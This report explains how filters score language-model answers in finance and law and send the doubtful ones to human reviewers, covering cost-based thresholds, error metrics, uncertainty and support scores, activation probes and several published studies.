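# Filters that send uncertain language-model outputs to human review in finance and law

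## How a review filter works and how its mistakes are counted

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by its estimated probability given the text so far. Banks, investment firms and law firms use these models to answer questions about documents, calculate figures and draft court papers. Errors in the output read as well as the rest. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the answer contains a date or figure that appears nowhere in the document. A review filter is software that checks the model's output before people act on it. It scores each output, or each claim in it, releases what seems reliable and sends the rest to a person.

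The idea is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, and later researchers called this ability a reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining. The input may be too ambiguous for the model to determine the right answer, or it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

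### One answer, from question to log

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm asks how a company's operating profit changed last year. A table in the company's annual filing, headed "in thousands of dollars", lists operating profit of 48,300 for the year and 46,000 for the year before. The generator, the part of the system that writes the answer, is here a language model. Usually, a search step picks passages out of the filing and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model answers that operating profit rose 5% to $48.3 million, helped by lower freight costs.

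The scorer gives this answer a number for how suspect it is. It can score the whole answer or each claim separately, which matters here because the profit figure and the remark about freight have different origins. Some scorers use a single measurement, and others use a second, smaller model to combine several. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined scorer for content moderation, which means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. Its inputs were the probabilities the language model gave to each possible verdict, the confidence it stated, and whether it marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. A simple regression learned from items with known answers to predict whether the verdict was correct. The combination ranked errors better than any single measurement for all seven language models tested on English text, but for only three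 of nine on short videos. It also needs several hundred outputs already marked right or wrong, which in a law firm or a bank is work for an expensive professional.

A threshold converts the score into a decision. If the scorer estimates a 6% chance of error and the threshold is 2%, the filter flags the answer. Routing then sends unflagged answers straight to the analyst and flagged ones to a reviewer's queue.

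How useful a review is depends on what the reviewer sees. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes an evidence packet for each value that software extracts from a financial document. The packet contains the value, the exact source text and its location, the row and column, any conversion rule, the confidence score and the result of any arithmetic check. For the analyst's question, it would show "48,300", the heading "in thousands of dollars" and the conversion to $48.3 million. A reviewer can then tell whether the software misread a digit, took the figure from the wrong column or got the scale wrong. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no trial of it with reviewers.

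The last part is the log, which in Lonkar's scheme records what the reviewer did, when and why, and whether anyone later corrected the answer. These entries let a firm distinguish between errors the reviewer caught, errors the reviewer accepted, correct answers the reviewer needlessly changed, and cases passed to someone else. A firm cannot do this if it records only that a review took place.

### Unsure and unsupported

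Scorers measure either uncertainty or support, which are easy to confuse. Uncertainty scorers measure how much probability the model gave to the words it wrote, or how much its answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Support scorers measure whether the source passages back the claim.

The remark about freight costs can pass a test of uncertainty but fail a test of support, because nothing in the profit table mentions freight. Companies often attribute higher profits to lower costs, and the model has processed many such sentences in training, so it may give this one a high probability every time. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, saw this happen when they gave models only the top-ranked passage for each question. When that passage lacked the decisive fact, some models produced a plausible answer from their training, and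 the answer still scored as probable.

An uncertainty score can also flag an answer that a support check passes. Suppose the filing also reports an "adjusted" operating profit of $51.9 million, and over ten runs the model gives $48.3 million six times and $51.9 million four times. The uncertainty score marks the answer as doubtful because the runs disagree. The support check passes the $48.3 million answer because the table gives that figure in the row the analyst asked about.

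A claim is unsupported if the source text contradicts it or does not contain enough information to settle it. *HalluGuard* (2025) illustrates both cases with a short news passage, which reports that Apple's shares hit a record after strong international sales, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion. One sample claim contradicts the passage. Another might well be true but is still unsupported, because it brings in the iPhone X and emerging markets, which the passage never mentions.

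Support and truth come apart in the other direction too. An answer that copies a misprint from a filing has support and is false. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore estimate the two separately and then combine them:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

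Suppose a support check gives a 10% chance that the filing backs the freight claim, and the claim would be true 95% of the time with backing and 60% without. The estimated probability that the claim is true is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60, or about 64%. For long answers, the method estimates the probability that a claim is true without backing by removing the passages from the model's input and measuring the probability the model still assigns to the claim from its own knowledge.

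Researchers disagree about which of these failures should count as errors. Fadeeva and her colleagues argue that a true statement from outside the passages is not an error, because fact-checking is about falsehood. Lonkar counts a critical value as wrong if the source contains no valid evidence for it, however plausible the value is. The stricter count seems better for a firm that may have to show where a figure came from, though it produces more flags.

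### Counting the mistakes

A filter can flag a correct output, which is a false alarm, or release a wrong one, which is a missed error. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a filter that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones will miss 8 errors and raise 96 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 96 | 864 | 960 |
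| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the filter flags (32 of 40, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags (96 of 960, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (32 of 128, or 25%), so three out of four answers sent to reviewers are correct. Coverage is the share of outputs released without review (872 of 1,000, or 87.2%). The released error rate is the share of released outputs that are wrong (8 of 872, or 0.9%). Without the filter, it would have been 4%.

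Researchers apply the standard labels to different events, so published results need careful reading. Bachar and colleagues use "false positive" for cases where their system trusts a wrong verdict, which are missed errors in this report's terms. Their "false negatives" are false alarms here.

The same arithmetic works for any filter. Write e for the share of outputs that are wrong, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Missed errors make up e(1 − r) of all outputs, an expression that *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses for checkpoints between cooperating AI agents. The filter flags er + (1 − e)f of all outputs, and precision is er divided by that sum.

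Precision therefore depends on how common errors are, even when the filter stays the same. Suppose a better model gives only 10 wrong answers in 1,000. The filter flags 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 correct answers. Precision drops to 8 in 107, about 7.5%, and the reviewer now reads more than twelve correct answers for each wrong one. The filter releases the other 893 answers, 2 of which are wrong, for a released error rate of 0.2%. The released answers are safer, but the review work is duller, which makes careful reading harder. To bring precision back to 25% at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2.4%.

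This also limits what a test set can show. Many test sets contain a far higher share of errors than daily work does, because their makers want enough errors to measure. On a set in which half the answers are wrong, the same filter would have a precision of 89%. A buyer who sees that figure and installs the filter where 1% of answers are wrong would get a precision of 7.5%.

The measures above are each calculated at a single threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the score's performance across all thresholds. It is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one correct answer, in which the wrong answer has the more suspicious score, with ties counting half. In the example, the 40 wrong answers and 960 correct ones form 38,400 pairs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the filter in the example produced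 only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be 0.85. It can be this high while precision is only 25% because AUROC doesn't take into account how rare errors are.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks answers backwards. Ansari and Agrahari found AUROCs of 0.285 and 0.20 for uncertainty scores in two of their combinations of model and data set when the model had a single passage to work from. A filter built on those scores would tend to release the unsupported answers and flag the supported ones. The samples were small, and the 0.20 comes from 100 answers of which only 7 had support, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals were still at or below 0.40. With a second passage, both values rose to about 0.75. AUROC also varied with the kind of error in the test, from 0.81 to 0.91 on errors that the researchers had planted in otherwise sound answers to an average of 0.58 on 875 answers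 that people had annotated.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) withheld a Llama 2 model's least certain answers to trivia questions. Withholding 5% of them raised accuracy on the rest from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Withholding 25% therefore caught about 64% of the errors, at a precision of about 40%, and left a released error rate of 7.4%. A stricter threshold never increases coverage, but as Lonkar points out, it does not always lower the released error rate. That depends on whether the additional answers it withholds are wrong more often than the ones it still releases.

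### Chow's rule for referring a case

None of these measures settles where the threshold should be. For that one needs the costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, c the cost of reviewing it and L the loss if a wrong answer gets through. Releasing the answer costs pL on average, and reviewing it costs c. Review is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than c, that is, when

p > c / L

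The literature credits this rule to Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it in general form as declining whenever the expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of declining. If a review costs $20 and a missed error costs $1,000, the cut-off is a 2% chance of error. An answer with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $50 and should go to a person, while one with a 1% chance has an expected loss of $10 and should not.

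At these prices, the 40 errors in the 1,000 answers cost $40,000 with no review, and reviewing everything costs $20,000. The filter costs $2,560 in reviews and $8,000 in missed errors, or $10,560 in all. With only 10 errors, the three totals are $10,000, $20,000 and $4,140. The filter's precision is then only 7.5%, but it still saves money because a review is worth its cost when an answer has more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

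The rule's most doubtful assumption is that review always corrects the error. Lonkar's version adds the reviewer's residual error rate to the cut-off, so if 3% of reviewed answers remain wrong, the cut-off rises from 2% to 5%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the condition that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the flagged cases. In the example, the model is right on 75% of those cases, so the reviewer must be right on more than 75%.

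The rule also assumes that p is the true probability. A real score is an estimate and needs calibration, meaning that stated confidence should match how often answers at that confidence are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that the rule is no longer optimal once the probabilities contain errors. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), however, the rule only needs the estimate to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. If the cut-off is a 2% chance of error, it makes no difference whether an answer's chance of being wrong is 10% or 30%.

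But with a cut-off of 2%, it is hardest to tell which side an answer falls on. Telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes many marked answers, because so few of them are wrong. Yu and colleagues had this problem when predicting dangerous water temperatures for salmon, where the cut-off for a day predicted safe was 1%. They trained an error estimator on 1,195 days, of which about 98 contained errors. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its average loss per day was higher, at 0.567 against 0.416 in units of one review, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. River data differ greatly from company filings, but any filter with a low cut-off faces the same difficulty, and a better AUROC alone is a weak reason to prefer one scorer to another.

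Language models do not supply reliable probabilities by themselves. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) restate the rule as a confidence threshold below which a model should escalate, which is 98% at the prices above. They inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often each model chose to escalate, on tasks that included loan approval. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low in one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

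Combining two scores can introduce another error. Suppose an uncertainty score puts the risk of an error at 1%, a support score puts it at 4%, and 4% of all answers are wrong. Averaging the scores gives 2.5%, which sends the answer to review. But the support score only matches the base rate, so it adds no information about this answer. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a formula for combining calibrated scores that rest on independent evidence. Under that formula, the combined risk is 1%, and the filter should release the answer. The two methods agree in most cases when the cut-off is 50%, so a test that counts only right and wrong decisions at that cut-off would hardly show the difference.

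Using a single loss L for every error is also a simplification. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph with "1,250.00" misread as "12,500.00", and notes that the same date can be a minor detail in a search index and critical when it fixes a filing deadline. If a review costs $20, the cut-off should be a 40% chance of error when an error costs $50, and a 0.02% chance when it costs $100,000. Using one cut-off for both will waste reviews on the $50 errors and miss too many of the $100,000 ones. A firm that cannot put a price on an error can instead set the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, or the lowest coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that in all three cases the best filter ranks answers by expected loss and cuts at one point, choosing randomly among ties if necessary.

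Finally, the rule assumes that there are always enough reviewers. A review budget is the share of outputs that they have time to check, and at 10% it would cover 100 of the 128 flags in the example. Yu and colleagues show that the cheapest policy under such a budget reviews the cases with the largest expected saving first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the saving depends on both the risk and whether the reviewer can repair the answer. They built 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong and two thirds of them based on financial tables and text, and allowed 144 reviews. Even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the errors unread. A queue sorted by risk alone contained almost as many errors as a perfect ranking would, but only about 43 of them had a correction that followed directly from the source. A queue that also weighed ease of correction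 and impact contained about 102 such errors.

Despite that gain, the second queue left more error unread when errors were weighted by severity, and in one run it left out every answer that had overstated the scope of its evidence. A lawyer might well prefer the queue with fewer quick repairs if it caught an overstated holding. Park and colleagues assigned the values for ease and impact themselves, without measuring any reviewers.

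### Answerability in regulated work

In banking, investment advice and legal practice, a named person or firm is legally answerable for the output, whoever or whatever drafted it, and must be able to show how someone checked it. This complicates the cost calculation in two ways. The loss from a missed error includes penalties and damage to a professional's standing, which are hard to express in dollars per answer. A correct answer can also cause trouble if nobody can trace it to a source.

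In the worked example, 872 answers reached users without anyone reading them. The firm can show how it checked each one only by pointing to the score, the threshold in force that day, the model version, the passages behind the answer and the tests that justified the threshold. Lonkar asks for much of this in the record of each extracted value. Lonkar also says that a missing score means the confidence is unavailable, and that the firm's policy must state in advance what happens to such a case. If the software treats a missing score as a pass, an unchecked answer is released looking the same as one that passed.

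## Financial answers that are wrong although the model is confident

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well a filter can find errors that a language model repeats when asked the same question again. The questions come from two public test sets built on real company filings. FinQA contains questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies, and answering them takes several steps of arithmetic. TAT-QA has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered the questions. Each model has 8 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small enough for a firm to run on its own machines.

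Research on model errors often fails to separate confident errors from uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examined text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues. Hallucination is the usual word for a model's false or invented statements. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

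### Four scores from the output and one from inside the model

The pieces of text that a language model writes are called tokens. The cheapest score is the average logarithm of their probabilities over the T tokens of an answer:

mean log-probability = (1/T) × Σ log P(token | all earlier text)

If the three tokens of a figure had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean of their natural logarithms would be −0.34. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. Wang used three versions: the mean over the whole output, the mean over the final answer, and the lowest value in the final answer.

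P(True) comes from a second prompt, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The model gives every possible next token a raw number z, and the score compares two of them:

P(True) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

If z is 3 for "true" and 1 for "false", P(True) is 0.88. Computing it requires running the model once more on the question, the filing excerpt and the answer.

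The agreement score measures how often the model repeats its original answer when it answers the question again with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Wang generated eight extra answers per question, so the score is the fraction of those eight that match the original.

Semantic entropy also needs repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings, because a model can express one idea in many ways. The software groups answers that mean the same and calculates

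H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an analyst asks how much operating profit grew when it rose from $46.0 million to $48.3 million. Five of eight answers are 5%, two are 4.8% and one is −5%. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and H is 0.29 + 0.35 + 0.26, or 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Eight different answers would give 2.08. Agreement depends on which answer the analyst received: it is 5/8 for 5% and 2/8 for 4.8%. The entropy is 0.90 either way.

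If all eight answers are the same wrong figure, 4.8%, they form one group with a share of 1, and H is zero, the lowest possible value. A filter that relies on semantic entropy therefore releases the answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for arbitrary wrong answers, which they describe as only a subset of hallucinations.

A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In these models, each layer of the network produces a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers for every token. Wang took the lists from the layer two thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over all the tokens of the output and called the result h. A logistic regression then turned h into a score:

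score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe only multiplies two lists of numbers once per answer. Wang trained a second probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

### Marking the answers and setting a baseline

A program marked each answer by comparing its final number with the answer key. It accepted differences of up to 2% and allowed for factors of 100 and 1,000 in either direction, so 0.05 and 5% counted as the same. It rejected any answer with the wrong sign. Allowing factors of 1,000 is lenient for finance, where mistaking thousands for millions can be a serious error. Wang therefore marked the answers again and counted every match that depended on a change of unit as wrong. The probe's lead among unanimous FinQA answers stayed about the same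 for two models and grew for Llama. A check of 120 answers with another language model suggested that 4 to 6% of the marks were wrong.

Wang trained each probe on some of the filings and tested it on others. TAT-QA has 1,138 usable questions on 278 documents, so a random split would have put questions about the same document in both the training and test sets. Wang found that this overlap can raise AUROC by up to 0.03.

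Another control used a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters, which has learned nothing. A probe on its activations still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on 800 FinQA questions by using surface features of the text. Wang therefore compares the results with a baseline of about 0.63 instead of 0.5, the level of chance.

### Wrong answers that the model repeated eight times

Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats matched it. Under the same matching rule, these answers all have a semantic entropy of zero, so neither entropy nor agreement can separate the wrong ones from the correct ones. The table gives the FinQA results, with shares of errors calculated from Wang's counts.

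| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.9% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Unanimous and wrong, share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Unanimous and wrong, share of all errors | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| AUROC among unanimous answers: best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC among unanimous answers: probe before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| AUROC among unanimous answers: probe on the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

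A filter that flagged every disagreement would still release 62% of Qwen's errors, but only 13% of Llama's. When Wang ranked all FinQA answers, agreement was a better score than the probe for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.764, although it takes far more computation.

Among unanimous answers, log-probability and P(True) were no better than the probe on the random network. This comparison is only approximate because Wang tested the random-network probe on a mixture of unanimous and other answers. Training a classifier on all the output scores together helped little, reaching at most 0.646.

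The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker. Among unanimous answers, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for the best output score, but each model had only 44 to 74 wrong answers in this group. For two of the three models, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. When the repeated answers disagreed, the combined output scores did better than the probe for all three models.

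On FinQA, the probe's lead over the combined output scores was largest for computation errors and wrong signs. In a computation error, the model finds the right figures but uses them wrongly. For example, dividing the $2.3 million increase by this year's profit instead of last year's gives 4.8% instead of 5%. Computation errors made up 38 to 53% of the confidently wrong answers, and the probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on them, against 0.50 to 0.56 for the output scores. On wrong signs, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the output scores 0.47 to 0.61. The gap was smaller when the model had left out a figure it needed, for example by reading the wrong row or year (0.66 to 0.76 against 0.57 to 0.69). The probe had no consistent advantage on errors of scale. Wang did not compare the probe with software that recalculates the figure from the filing, which might catch many of the same computation errors.

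Wang's probe applied before the answer was generated did almost as well as the other probe, with a difference of only 0.002 for Llama. A score computed before the answer cannot depend on a mistake in the written calculation, so it may partly measure how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this in models that run the same layers repeatedly. After accounting for difficulty, it found that activations from early in the reasoning added little when ranking answers to different questions, but still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

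Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also tested whether the probe detects errors or mostly recognizes hard questions. They had models solve each of 50 mathematics problems five times. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe's average error score was 0.48 on wrong solutions and 0.28 on correct solutions to the same problems. With 14 billion parameters, the averages were closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. A probe that mostly recognizes hard questions is still useful for sorting a review queue, because models make more errors on hard questions, but it is less useful for choosing between drafts. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose one of twelve solutions from the 3-billion-parameter model, 62% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer.

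### What 200 reviews catch in 1,000 answers

A firm with a fixed review budget doesn't need a threshold, because it can review the most suspicious answers first. Wang reports the share of errors caught at several budgets. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, reviewing 20% of answers caught 45% of errors with the probe and 37% with P(True). With 301 errors in 1,000 answers, that is about 135 errors caught with the probe and 111 with P(True).

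| Ranking | Errors caught | Correct answers reviewed | Errors released | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 140 | 241 | 30% |
| P(True) | 111 | 89 | 190 | 24% |
| Probe | 135 | 65 | 166 | 21% |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 101 | 13% |

The probe caught 24 more errors than P(True) with the same amount of review work. The gain came from confidently wrong answers, of which the probe caught about 74 and P(True) about 43. P(True) did slightly better on the remaining errors. For Gemma, the probe caught 44% of errors and P(True) caught 32%. For Llama, the probe and the combined output scores each caught 38%, and P(True) caught 36%. Wang also tried dividing the review between visibly uncertain answers and answers the probe ranked as suspicious, but this did not reliably improve on the probe alone.

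Even a perfect ranking releases 101 errors, because there are more errors than reviews. A firm therefore needs to know how many errors additional reviews would find. By Wang's figures, the first 100 reviews in the probe's order find 81 errors, the next 100 find 54 and the third 100 find 39, whereas random selection would find 30 each time. At the earlier prices of $20 a review and $1,000 a missed error, the third hundred costs $2,000 and prevents $39,000 in losses. The firm should therefore review every answer if it can find enough reviewers. With models this inaccurate, the probe helps a firm choose which answers to review first when reviewers are scarce, but its ranking gives no good reason to release the other 800 answers unread.

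### Closed models and new tasks

A probe needs the model's activations, so it works only on models that a firm runs itself. Wang notes that, of the scores tested, only log-probability and P(True) can be used with a model reached through another company's service.

Using a second model may help with this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied science and trivia questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 repeats. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Probes trained and tested on the same question set also did worse on the repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 compared with 0.86 to 0.96. The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Llama-3.1-70B and trained a probe on Llama's activations. On repeated errors in the science questions, this probe scored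 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations. The second model needs only the text, so the method could in principle check answers from a closed model, but Tan and colleagues tested only models whose activations they could read.

A probe also needs retraining for each task. When Wang trained probes on FinQA and tested them on TAT-QA, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output scores. That is a large drop, given that both datasets ask about similar documents. Retraining is easy when a program can grade thousands of numerical answers, but people have to grade written advice.

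### Larger models and reasoning

Wang tested no large models. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports accuracies on FinQA of 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% for GPT-5.4, and on TAT-QA of 96% and 94%. The two models therefore err less often than Wang's on FinQA, the harder set, but still get 17% and 20% of its questions wrong. These figures do not show how many of the errors the models would repeat.

Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Agreement scores may therefore miss a higher share of the errors that larger models make.

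Results on commercial models are similar, with some exceptions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 repeats per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeats agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a small check on 48 questions, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Multiple choice exaggerates the problem compared with questions about a filing, which have no list of options, because part of the agreement reflects a preference for certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

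Ding's data also weaken the case for asking a second model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Tan and colleagues had found much less overlap: Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated. Tan's questions had no fixed options, so the models could give many more different wrong answers.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes leading models' errors on the US law school admission test as deterministic, with models usually choosing the same wrong option five times out of five. But its figures for GPT-5 suggest that checking whether repeated answers agree can catch many errors. On 1,037 questions, the model's first answer was wrong about 28 times, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of those errors. The five answers differed on about 75 questions, including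 those 18, so a filter that flagged every disagreement would have caught at least 18 of the 28 errors.

Another option for closed models is to ask them to state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared stated confidence with results and found that larger models within a generation were better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, was the worst in the study. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that stated confidence, P(True) and agreement were all weakly related to correctness, and the sample was too small to rank the three.

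Wang also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes long working before it answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with the mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

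Turning a model's reasoning on or off can also change what a score means. In Althoubi's 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability for the answer pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off and to a wrong one with reasoning on. This finding is based on the sign of log-probability's weight in a formula that combines six scores, so log-probability might behave differently on its own. Even so, a firm that turns reasoning on or off should retest its filter before relying on it.

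Probes retain some value on reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.852 on mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. However, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) found that no single probe located the failing step better than a rule based only on the length of the working. A reviewer who receives a flag from a probe therefore still has to check the whole calculation.

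### Disputed test sets and a filter in use

Some published results for detectors are too high because of how researchers built the test sets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six test sets, four of which put the known answer into the model's input. On one of these four, a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on the same set, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Wang's models wrote their own answers, so this flaw does not affect the FinQA results.

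On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, probes trained on marked answers scored about 0.88 on average across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters. For the main model, Llama-3.3-70B, P(True) scored 0.60 and log-probability 0.56. Comparing wording scored 0.77, so part of the probes' success may also come from wording.

The results were much worse on RAGTruth, where the answers draw on supplied passages, as an analyst's would. Two leading probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and on questions about legal cases they scored 0.48 and 0.53. According to the paper's text, every method scored 0.57 or below on RAGTruth, but its results table shows 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten answers. These results are a strong reason not to assume that Wang's figures for calculations also apply to written answers.

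*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter already in use at the US bank Capital One, where a system writes answers to customer-support agents' questions from internal instructions. The filter runs each answer through Llama 3.1 8B and feeds the activations, token by token, to a small network trained on answers that the bank's experts had marked. The network gives the answer a confidence score, and if the score is too low, the agent sees no answer. The AUROC was 0.772, against 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. The extra run through the model took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on average, depending on the setting. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

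Without the filter, 10% of answers were wrong. At the setting the researchers highlight, the filter withheld 29.9% of answers, and 5% of the rest were wrong. Per 1,000 answers, it withheld about 65 of the 100 wrong ones and 234 correct ones. A looser setting withheld 144 answers per 1,000 and still caught about 49 errors. The stricter setting therefore withheld 155 more answers to catch roughly 16 more errors. Withholding 155 answers at random from those the looser setting released would have caught about 9 errors, because about 6% of the released answers were wrong.

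## Sorting financial answers into release, quick review and senior review

Many firms use models that run on another company's servers, so they cannot read the activations that a probe needs. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built a scorer for this situation, a separate, smaller language model that takes a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The paper includes a worked example in which an investment firm uses the score to decide whether to release an answer without review, send it to a junior analyst or send it to a senior one.

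### A scorer that needs only the text

The scorer's input contains the name of the test set, the name of the model that answered, the question and the answer, followed by the line "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". The software cuts the question to 1,500 characters and the answer to 800. The scorer gives each of the two replies a raw number, and the formula for P(True) converts these into a probability that the answer is correct.

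P(True) usually comes from a model that hasn't been specially trained to mark answers, but Hayes and colleagues trained their scorer on 32,419 marked answers. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, gave these answers to questions from 20 public test sets. Programs marked the answers on 15 of the sets, and GPT-5-mini marked the other five against written criteria. The researchers favoured sets on which strong models get 20 to 80% of the questions right, because these models make few errors on easy questions. Training adjusted a small set of parameters added to the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B, and took two to three hours on four graphics processors.

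On 1,953 answers to questions kept out of its training, the Pinocchio scorer had an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose answers were not used in training, including 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra. Repeated sampling did much worse than Pinocchio on hard questions. On 700 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy, which uses repeated sampling, had an AUROC of 0.476, against 0.811 for Pinocchio.

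Like Wang's probe, the scorer might do well because it detects hard questions. To test this, Hayes and colleagues compared answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The AUROC was 0.726, so the score also depends on the answer itself.

The scorer's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813 when its input left out the names of the test set and the model. This matters for a financial firm because an analyst's questions don't come from a test set. The input's 1,500 characters also leave little room for a filing excerpt, so the scorer usually cannot check a figure against its source. Figures that don't match their source are common when the search step fails. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of twenty models fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search had not found enough context.

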